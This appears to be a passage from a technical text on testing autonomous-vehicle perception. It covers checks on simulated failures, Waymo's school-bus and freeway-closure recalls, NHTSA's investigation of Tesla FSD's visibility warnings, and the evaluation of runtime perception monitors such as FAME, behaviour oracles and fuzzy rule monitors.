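Before retraining, engineers can check whether the simulated failure also appears in recordings. Suppose the detector misses 12% of pedestrians in simulated low sun, and the recordings contain 50 separate low-sun encounters with pedestrians. About six misses would agree with the simulation. If there are none, the real miss rate is almost certainly lower, since a 12% rate would give no misses in 50 encounters only 0.2% of the time. The simulated glare may be too strong, and retraining on images made with it could fit the detector to unrealistic conditions.

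Failure rates in the simulator and in the recordings can still match by coincidence. A stricter test is to rebuild each recorded encounter in the simulator, with the same positions, speeds and sunlight, and compare the results case by case. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in the recordings and 10 of 100 in the rebuilt scenes. If eight of the missed pedestrians are the same in both, the simulator probably reproduces the cause of the failures. An overlap of only one is no more than chance would produce, so the simulator may match the failure rate without reproducing the cause.

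Failures that appear only on the road are also useful because they suggest that the simulator lacks a parameter. If recordings contain too few examples, the developer can stage the scene on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. The last check, after retraining, should use real images from the region that were not used in training. If the detector has improved on simulated images of low sun but not on these real ones, it has probably learned features specific to the simulated images.

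Simulated tests may be a better guide to which of two versions will fail less often in reality than to how often either will fail. Dawson and colleagues' repaired overtaking policy, for example, did better than the original both in simulation and on the scale-model car, but both policies failed more often on the car.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off, Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to pull away too early.

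Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect report filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had long had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

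This was a regression in the sense used above, because according to Waymo the older features had not caused this behaviour before the release. The predictions might have looked fine, or even better than before, in a test of that component alone, so finding the problem would have required testing the whole system while it waited for a school bus. Waymo has not published what tests it ran before the release.

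The company's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. No one issued a ticket. A video from Atlanta made public another case from that month. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street, crossing in front of the bus near children getting off, and turning left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

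Waymo's engineers were by then analysing a rise in such events, and identified the behaviour that month. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

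Austin's school district had an independent record. All 519 of its buses had carried cameras that film passing vehicles since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November the district's lawyer wrote that Waymo had committed five violations since its 5 November letter describing its software updates. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some cars may still have had the old software. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and the company refused.

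In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo told The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*) that it collected data on different light patterns and conditions. The session could supply useful training data but could not show that a fix worked. Even 100 trials without a failure would have left a failure rate of up to 3% possible, and a car park has no oncoming traffic or side streets full of parked cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed.

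One of the later cases, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. A Waymo car without passengers approached a bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

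The district's count of violations rose from 19 in early December to 24 by mid-January. Between August and early March, the district issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A fleet that shares the same software will keep making the same mistake until the company changes that software.

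On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, adds that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

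### Why the violations continued

NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued after the fix, but not whether the fix made violations rarer. About nine weeks passed between the broad release of the faulty software and the end of the rollout, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query. If the weekly number of incidents had stayed the same, about 80% would have come after the fix. NHTSA has said only that a majority did. If the share was 51%, the weekly number fell by almost three-quarters, and if it was 95%, the weekly number rose almost fivefold. According to Bot Mutiny, the totals in the filing are confidential. The calculation assumes that NHTSA's count covers the whole period, and it ignores changes in the number of cars.

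Waymo's reply is equally hard to interpret. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and the first known case, in September 2025, led to no ticket. The months since March also include the summer holidays. Estimating the failure rate requires a missing figure, the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars have encountered, which NHTSA requested in December 2025. If the cars had passed none illegally in 30,000 encounters, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.01%, but with only 300 encounters the rate could be as high as 1%. Testing the claim that the cars are better than human drivers requires the same figure and a comparable one for people. Austin's cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year, but from a far larger number of vehicles.

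The cause of the early violations is fairly clear, although the explanation comes from Waymo itself. There is also good evidence that a remote assistant's wrong answer allowed the January violation. In that case the car stopped and waited, so the behaviour described in the recall did not cause it to pass the bus. But the car's software apparently could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, and nobody has explained why. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

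The causes of the other violations after the fix remain unknown. Some may have come from the original fault in situations that the fix didn't cover, and others from different faults. Hafezizadeh said that some cars did not stop before passing, which is hard to reconcile with a fault in which the car waits and then treats itself as being in the way. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) of nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. (Reuters gives six for Atlanta.) If any of the nine happened before the release, they must have had a different cause.

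It is also unclear how much the case shows about retraining, because Waymo has not said whether it retrained a neural network. It has described the fix as a change in the car's priorities, along with other improvements around school buses. The case is better evidence about how to check a fix. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the January violation, because the decision also depended on a person in another state who answered a question.

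### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes repeatedly in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the first cases. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones.

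The April measures addressed cars driving past a sign on a ramp into planned closures. In May the cars were already on the freeway and entered the closed lane from the next one. Waymo concluded that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A search for other ways into a closed lane, such as gaps between cones, might have found this related failure before it happened on the road.

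Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

More incidents followed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. On 10 November, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic, and briefly used the shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure,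 much as it had restricted them after the flooded-road recall earlier in the year.

In both cases, further incidents followed the fix and the return to service. The causes were also similar, since Waymo said both times that its cars had prioritized the wrong aim, either clearing the way for a bus or avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A fix that changes priorities needs testing wherever those aims conflict, including situations where the old priorities were right. For example, a car that has learned to stay out of coned-off lanes at all costs could brake too late for debris in its own lane.

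The freeway evidence is stronger in one respect, because the autumn incidents came at least three months after the June software had reached every car. It still doesn't show that the June fix was useless. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, and the November recall also covers its newer, sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. The autumn incidents could have had the causes Waymo identified in June or new ones.

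## Conditions in which the monitor fails too

Fixes sometimes fail, and a search can miss a failure region, so monitors are meant to catch the errors that remain. But a monitor often uses the same camera image as the detector it checks, so glare that hides a pedestrian from the detector can also keep the monitor from detecting the error.

### What each kind of monitor can miss

The simplest monitor uses the component's own confidence score and raises an alarm when the score is low. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so developers can't use the raw scores to detect failures. The scores also don't help when a detector misses a pedestrian completely, because without a bounding box there is no score to check.

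An anomaly monitor measures how far the current image is from the training images, as did the score that predicted the robot arm's weaknesses. It raises no alarm when the component makes a mistake on an ordinary-looking image. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unusual images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions.

Retraining can make an anomaly monitor worse. Suppose developers add thousands of low-sun images to the training data, and the detector's miss rate in low sun falls from 12% to 4%. If they also add those images to the monitor's reference set, the monitor will classify low-sun scenes as normal and may no longer raise an alarm in the 4% of cases the detector still misses.

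A consistency monitor compares sources that should agree, such as two cameras, a camera and a radar, or successive frames. If a car appears in nine frames and vanishes in the tenth, the monitor raises an alarm. Like the search for disagreements in unlabelled recordings, it misses errors that all its sources share, such as failing to detect a pedestrian hidden by glare throughout the approach. Adding a radar helps because sunlight doesn't blind it. But according to Ferreira and colleagues, backup sensors don't solve the problem of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck.

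A learned failure predictor works like the ones that help choose test scenarios, but it checks the component during operation. It too can miss failures unlike those in its training data. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the training data could be images labelled by whether the plane then strayed from the centreline. Developers need to train the predictor on images the component wasn't trained on, because the component makes relatively few errors on its own training images.

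Giving the monitor a simpler, separate sensor makes shared failures less likely but can cause more false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking, where the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can measure the distance to both but can't tell them apart, so a monitor that relied on it alone would have to stop the car for both.

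### When the component is wrong and the monitor is silent

Suppose a detector misses 4% of objects in glare, and its monitor catches 90% of the detector's errors on average. Multiplying the two figures suggests that 0.4% of objects in glare go undetected without an alarm. But if the monitor catches only 40% of the errors in glare, the real figure is

$$0.04 \times (1 - 0.40) = 0.024$$

or 2.4%, six times as high. The 90% average can still be correct. If about 4% of all the detector's errors happen in glare, the monitor only has to catch 92% of the others.

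The quantity that matters is therefore the probability of a joint failure, in which the component is wrong and the monitor stays silent. Over all conditions it is

$$P(\text{joint failure}) = \sum_c p(c)\,e(c)\,s(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of objects that the car meets in condition $c$, $e(c)$ is the share of those that the component misses, and $s(c)$ is the share of those misses for which the monitor raises no alarm.

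A search that looks only at the component or only at the monitor can pick the wrong condition, as in this invented example:

| Condition | Detector misses | Monitor catches | Missed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 10% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Glare | 4% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Heavy snow | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

The detector is worst at night and the monitor is worst in snow, but they are most likely to fail together in glare, leaving the car to miss an object without warning. If 20% of objects appear at night and 0.5% in glare, however, night accounts for about eight times as many of these joint failures as glare. A developer should therefore start with night driving to reduce the total, but needs to know about glare when deciding when the car should slow down.

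Measuring the monitor's catch rate takes a lot of data because only the component's errors count toward it. The developer needs about 2,500 objects in glare to collect 100 that the component misses. If the monitor catches 40 of those 100, its true catch rate in glare is probably between 30% and 50%.

### A search objective for joint failures

In simulation, developers can search for joint failures directly. The requirement is "the car stays safe, or the monitor raises an alarm in time". In signal temporal logic, "or" takes the higher of two scores, so the search looks for the scenario $x$ with the lowest value of

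$$J(x) = \max\big(\rho(x),\ a(x)\big)$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the robustness score of the run with the car's response to alarms switched off. The second score, $a(x)$, is the highest alarm level before a deadline, minus the level that triggers an alarm. The developer first scales both scores to a similar range. $J$ is negative only if the car violates its safety requirement and the monitor gives no timely alarm:

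| Run | Safety score $\rho$ | Alarm score $a$ | $J$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Failure with a warning |
| B | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | No warning needed |
| C | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Joint failure |

The deadline matters because a late alarm can be as useless as none. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car needs 60 + 64 = 124 metres to stop. The alarm must therefore come at least 4.1 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle, and an alarm that comes one second before impact should be counted as missed.

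To find the most frequent joint failures, the search can instead maximise $p(x)\,e(x)\,s(x)$, the product from the formula above. A developer could also simulate the whole car with its alarm response switched on and search for the lowest $\rho$. This tests what happens on the road, but a collision could come from a monitor that raised no alarm or from a response that was too weak, and the developer would have to check which.

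The search resembles Lee and colleagues' comparison of two collision-avoidance systems, but it looks for runs in which both the component and its monitor fail, rather than only one of them.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a procedure closer to a joint search, called proactive stressing. It is part of FAME, a framework for building monitors from written safety rules. Developers generate scenarios with sensor faults, rain, fog, glare or hidden objects, each intended to break the current rules while staying within the operational design domain. They then sort the results into false alarms and real hazards that the component missed, and adjust the rules' thresholds and time windows. The procedure therefore tests the rules as well as the detector.

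### How well FAME's monitor worked

Yang and Wang tried FAME on a pedestrian detector, YOLOv4, in the CARLA simulator. The rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A program turned this rule into a monitor that used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

The experiments covered 100 normal scenarios with clear visibility and 100 challenging ones that varied rain, fog and the sun's angle and partly hid pedestrians behind street furniture. The monitor raised no false alarms in the normal scenarios, so its true false-alarm rate there is probably below 3.6%. That limit may not hold in fog or glare, where confidence scores are likely to fluctuate more.

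In the challenging scenarios, the detector broke the rule in 31 runs, and the monitor caught 29 of them (93.5%). With so few failures, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The detector and the monitor both failed in the other two runs, so the joint failure rate was 2% of the challenging runs.

The monitor caught one failure when the car turned a corner into low sun. Glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor caught this because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area ahead. It caught another failure when a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The detector never fully lost this pedestrian, so the error may have been harmless.

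In both of the failures the monitor missed, the detector labelled a pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue, with high confidence. The monitor's rule covered low or unsteady confidence but not wrong labels. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, but the car would still have had no warning. They propose a new rule that the detector must never label a pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the true label of every object. On the road, the monitor would need other evidence, for example that an object labelled as a statue is walking.

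The 93.5% is also less independent than it sounds, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The result therefore mainly shows that the monitor can apply its rule, and is weaker evidence about dangers the rule leaves out. The challenging scenarios varied the weather and light systematically, but no search focused on cases in which the monitor raised no alarm, so there may be other gaps like the statue.

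### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A catch rate treats all errors as equally dangerous and ignores the cost of false alarms. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that avoid this. For each test case, the developer estimates two totals for what happens after the component's prediction: $S$, a safety score, and $M$, a score for progress on the task, such as getting to the destination. The measures are averages over all the test cases:

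$$\text{safety gain} = \text{average of } \big(S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}\big)$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \text{average of } \big(S_{\text{perfect component}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}\big)$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \text{average of } \big(M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}\big)$$

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the component without a monitor. In the simplest version, $S$ is 0 for an error without an alarm and 1 for everything else. In the glare example, the average $S$ is 0.96 without the monitor, 0.976 with it and 1 with a perfect detector. The safety gain is therefore 0.016, and the residual hazard is 0.024, which is the joint failure rate.

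More realistic scores can change whether a monitor appears to make the car safer. Suppose an alarm makes the car brake hard, and braking for no reason lowers the safety score by 0.05 because another car may hit it from behind. If the monitor raises false alarms for 20% of the objects that the detector gets right, these lower the score by 0.96 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0096, and the safety gain falls to 0.0064. At 40%, the gain becomes −0.0032, so the car would be safer in glare without the monitor.

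These measures are still averages, so they can hide poor performance in a particular condition, just as a detector's overall score does. Developers should calculate them separately for each known failure region.

Guerin and colleagues also warn that the results apply only to one component in one operational design domain, so developers need to test the monitor again after retraining the detector. Retraining may mostly remove errors that the monitor was already catching. Suppose it reduces the detector's misses in glare from 4% to 2.5%, but the monitor now catches only 10% of them instead of 40%. The detector's misses fall by 38%, but those the monitor also fails to catch fall only from 2.4% to 2.25%.

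### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor fails to do so.

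The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings where the alert was also late or absent. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so they fit the definition of a joint failure.

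Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The estimate also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA says its concern covers both the original monitor and the updated one. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

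There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting system also receives nothing if a crash destroys the equipment that the car uses to send data. The system may therefore be most likely to miss the most serious crashes.

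As with Waymo's school buses, we can't calculate a failure rate from the number of failures alone, because we don't know how often the monitor warned drivers in good time or how much the cars drive in glare, fog and dust.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for some of the missing figures. They include the monthly mileage driven with FSD, the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. The request covers two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which appear to be an older and a newer version of the monitor. It does not explicitly ask for the alarm and miss counts to be split by condition, so the answers could still leave the catch rate in glare unknown.

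The agency also asks Tesla about every change since April 2023 meant to prevent needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, and whether the change made the system miss more real cases. In the glare example, a higher alarm threshold might lower the overall catch rate only from 90% to 88% but halve the rate in glare from 40% to 20%, which would raise joint failures there from 2.4% to 3.2%. The agency also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If the driver doesn't notice the alert, the effect is much the same as if the monitor had stayed silent.

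Most of Tesla's answers are not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers the marked parts of its first response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response is entirely confidential. Tesla argued that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. It also described FSD as a driver-assistance system. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation of FSD, summarises the company's general defence that it has repeatedly told drivers the car can't drive itself and they must be ready to intervene at all times.

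That defence has some force, because a driver can usually see fog or a low sun without an alert. But the driver may not know that the software has lost track of the car ahead, and NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware of the problem. Tesla has also promoted FSD as able to handle poor visibility. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. In April 2025, Tesla also said that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and for a list of the cars that use the technique.

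Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon counting, the details of each crash and the effects of reducing false alarms. The questions about the monitor's error counts and the yellow alert kept the August deadline. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. By early December 2026, there had been no public report of a recall or of the agency closing the case.

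## Using known weak regions during operation

If developers know about a failure region but can't fix it completely, they can make the car more cautious there. As the car drives, its software estimates the current conditions and checks whether they lie in the region. If they do, the software changes how the car drives or how readily its monitor raises an alarm.

Some conditions are easy to estimate. The car can calculate where the sun is from its position, its heading and the time, so it can check for "sun below ten degrees and ahead of the car" without using the camera. The check would trigger needlessly on an overcast evening unless the car also checked for cloud. But "pedestrian in pale clothing" can't work as a trigger, because the car would have to detect the pedestrian first. Developers therefore have to define the region by things the car can measure, even if that makes it wider than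 the one they found in simulation.

Local weather is hard to estimate from weather stations. Waymo (2022) points out that stations are typically at airports, and that conditions can differ between places as close as San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. One station, on a mountain at 3,553 feet, is above most of the Bay Area's clouds.

Developers can allow for errors in the car's estimate of conditions by adding a margin. Suppose a detector is weak when visibility is below 100 metres, and the error in the car's estimate of visibility has a standard deviation of 20 metres. If the car becomes cautious when its estimate falls below 100 metres, it will miss half of the cases right at the edge of the weak region. If the threshold is 140 metres, it will miss about 2% of them, but it will also be cautious in some fog that the detector can handle.

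The mildest response is to lower the monitor's alarm threshold. The car can also slow down, rely more on other sensors, hand over to a person or stop. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 14 m/s hit a pedestrian whom it detected only 15 metres ahead. To stop within 13 metres and keep the required 2-metre gap, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$0.3v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7} \le 13$$

which gives about 11.5 m/s. If glare shortens the detection distance to 15 metres, slowing from 50 to 41 km/h is therefore enough, and the car doesn't need to know whether a pedestrian is there.

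### What an alarm means inside the region

The same alarm is much more likely to be correct in a region where errors are common. If the component's error rate is $e$, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of errors and raises false alarms in a share $f$ of the other cases, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{c\,e}{c\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

Take a monitor that catches 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 2%:

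| Conditions | Error rate | Chance of an error after an alarm | Chance of an error without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the region | 0.1% | 4% | 0.02% |
| Inside the region | 5% | 68% | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the monitor's alarms are correct inside the region, compared with 1 in 25 outside it. When the monitor is silent inside the region, the chance of an error (last column) is still about ten times the overall error rate outside it.

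The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well everywhere, but the glare example in the previous section showed that it may not. If the monitor catches only 40% of errors inside the region and its false-alarm rate rises to 10%, only 17% of alarms there are correct, and the chance of an error when there is no alarm rises to 3.4%.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the component is failing, $C_m$ the cost of a missed failure and $C_n$ the cost of a needless intervention. Without an intervention, the expected cost is $p\,C_m$. With one, it is $(1-p)\,C_n$, assuming that the intervention always prevents the harm. The car should intervene when the first is larger, which means when

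$$p > \frac{C_n}{C_n + C_m}$$

Applied to the monitor above, the rule gives different answers depending on how the costs compare:

| Cost of a missed failure, relative to a needless intervention | Intervene if $p$ is above | Outside the region | Inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | Never | After an alarm |
| 50 times | 2.0% | After an alarm | After an alarm |
| 100 times | 1.0% | After an alarm | Always |

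One car can use several rows at once because some responses have greater downsides than others. The car might slow by 10 km/h whenever it is inside the region, since this has little downside, but stop in traffic only after an alarm, since stopping has a much greater one.

The rule also shows how far to lower the alarm threshold. The odds of an error are about 53 times as high inside the region (0.05/0.95 compared with 0.001/0.999), so evidence 53 times weaker justifies the same response.

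If an intervention prevents only a share $r$ of the harm, $r\,C_m$ replaces $C_m$ in the rule. If $r$ is one half, the threshold in the last row rises from 1% to 2%, and the car should no longer intervene without an alarm. Developers have to judge the costs, and a crash may be thousands of times worse than a brief slowdown. Following the rule strictly would then make the car slow down almost all the time, so developers also have to decide how much delay is acceptable.

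### Learning to predict the component's behaviour

Developers can also train a second network to recognise the weak conditions from the camera image. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes this approach, which Langford developed with Betty Cheng at Michigan State University. The work goes as follows:

1. Choose a condition that a program can add to images, such as raindrops on the lens, and describe it with parameters such as the drops' size and position.
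2. Search for parameter values that affect the component in as many different ways as possible.
3. Apply each set of values to recorded images and measure how well the component does.
4. Train a second network, called a behaviour oracle, to predict the component's behaviour from the altered images.
5. During operation, run this network on the camera images and switch to another way of driving when it predicts poor behaviour.

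The search in the second step, Enki, is an evolutionary search for novelty. It compares the component's behaviour under each new condition with its behaviour under the conditions already in an archive, and scores the new one by its average distance from the nearest of them. Suppose the archive holds raindrops that leave an image classifier with accuracies of 90%, 88% and 30%, and the score uses the two nearest. A new raindrop that gives 89% scores 1, while one that gives 60% scores 29 and is more likely to enter the archive. (Enki can also compare which of the network's neurons are active.)

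This variety helps when training a predictor. Most random raindrops may be harmless, and a predictor trained on them could score well by always predicting good behaviour. In Langford's tests, Enki's raindrops spread the accuracy more evenly than random ones and caused more errors overall. After 30 generations, the search showed that large drops near the centre of the image produced the widest range of behaviour. Retraining on Enki's conditions also made the networks more robust, with results at least as good as those from retraining on random ones.

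Langford trained behaviour oracles for object detectors on two driving-image datasets, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, and demonstrated adaptation during operation on a small rover with a camera and an ultrasonic range finder. The range finder matters because a system that stops relying on its camera needs another source of information to keep moving safely.

Enki can find harmful combinations of conditions that nobody had considered. Like the other searches, though, it covers only conditions the developers can simulate, so an oracle that never trained on snow may predict normal behaviour in snow. For follow-up tests, Langford suggests placing real drops on a lens, matching the sizes and positions the search found.

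### A monitor with readable rules

A behaviour oracle is itself a neural network, so developers can't easily see why it flags an image as unreliable. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) replace it with a fuzzy monitor, which learns rules that people can read. "Fuzzy" means that conditions can partly match a rule.

Each training example describes the conditions of one image and records whether the detector missed an object. The conditions include weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and clearness. The method groups similar conditions around a typical example, called a prototype. The degree to which new conditions $o$ belong to the group with prototype $p$ is

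$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p \rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the group is spread. Conditions identical to the prototype score 1, those at a distance of $\sigma$ score 0.5 and those at three times that distance score 0.1. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a public driving-image dataset, using an existing YOLOv5 detector. The monitor formed ten groups and rated the detector unreliable in two. One covered clear nights on city streets, with brightness near 18, contrast near 2.2 and clearness near 0.12, and the other covered overcast days on city streets.

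They used these groups to write an operational design domain in the format of ISO 34503, the standard for such descriptions. It allows driving in clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy weather, on city streets and highways, at any time of day, except in conditions like those of the two unreliable groups. An engineer can read this list and question it, for example by asking why it allows snow.

They then compared the monitor with three standard classifiers and with random alarms, using the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost from the previous section. Dividing the safety gain by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard gives the share of misses that each monitor caught. A hazardous miss is one that could make the car hit a stopped car ahead:

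| Monitor | All misses caught | Images with a false alarm | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm, hazardous misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 51% | 23.6% | 40% | 43.1% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 20.6% | 23% | 39.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 20.8% | 38% | 39.1% |
| Neural network | 7% | 5.0% | 85% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 4% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor had by far the fewest false alarms, mainly because it rarely raised an alarm. Its published rates are consistent with 84 alarms on 2,626 test images, 46 of them on images where the detector had missed an object. The detector missed at least one object in 41% of all the images, so 84 random alarms would have been correct about 35 times. The rules therefore identify harder conditions only slightly better than chance.

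None of the fuzzy monitor's 84 alarms came in the 13 images with a hazardous miss. With so few alarms, that could easily be bad luck, but the test still gives no evidence that the monitor prevents collisions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it improves safety more than the other monitors while keeping the system available, but their results support only the claim about availability. They attribute the low safety gain to the detector's reliability in the allowed conditions, which leaves little for a monitor to improve. Hazardous misses were rare, but every other monitor caught at least one.

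The rules may be more useful for writing and reviewing the operational design domain than for raising alarms. The test also made the monitor's task easier, because people had labelled the weather, road type and time of day in each image. A car would have to estimate these itself, and a wrong estimate could select the wrong rule.

### Correcting the perception output

The system can assume the worst case consistent with its perception output instead of raising an alarm. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) add a correction between the perception software and the controller, without changing either. If the detector places a car 20 metres ahead, and past errors suggest that the true distance is between 14 and 22 metres, the controller acts as if the car were 14 metres away.

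Their test system follows another car and stays in its lane, using one network to detect the car and another to find the lane markings. To measure how large the networks' errors can be, they drove for three hours in the CARLA simulator in 20 kinds of weather and collected about 5,000 pairs of reported and true states. A state includes the distance to the car ahead, the distance from the lane centre and the car's angle to the lane.

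They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose internal values are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Running it repeatedly on the same report gives a different estimate of the true state each time, and together the estimates form a set of possible states. At each moment, the correction works as follows:

1. Take the report from the perception software and generate the set of possible true states.
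2. Discard any from which no control action could keep the car safe.
3. Give each remaining state a risk score, which rises as the car gets closer to a collision or the edge of the lane.
4. Pass the riskiest state to the controller.

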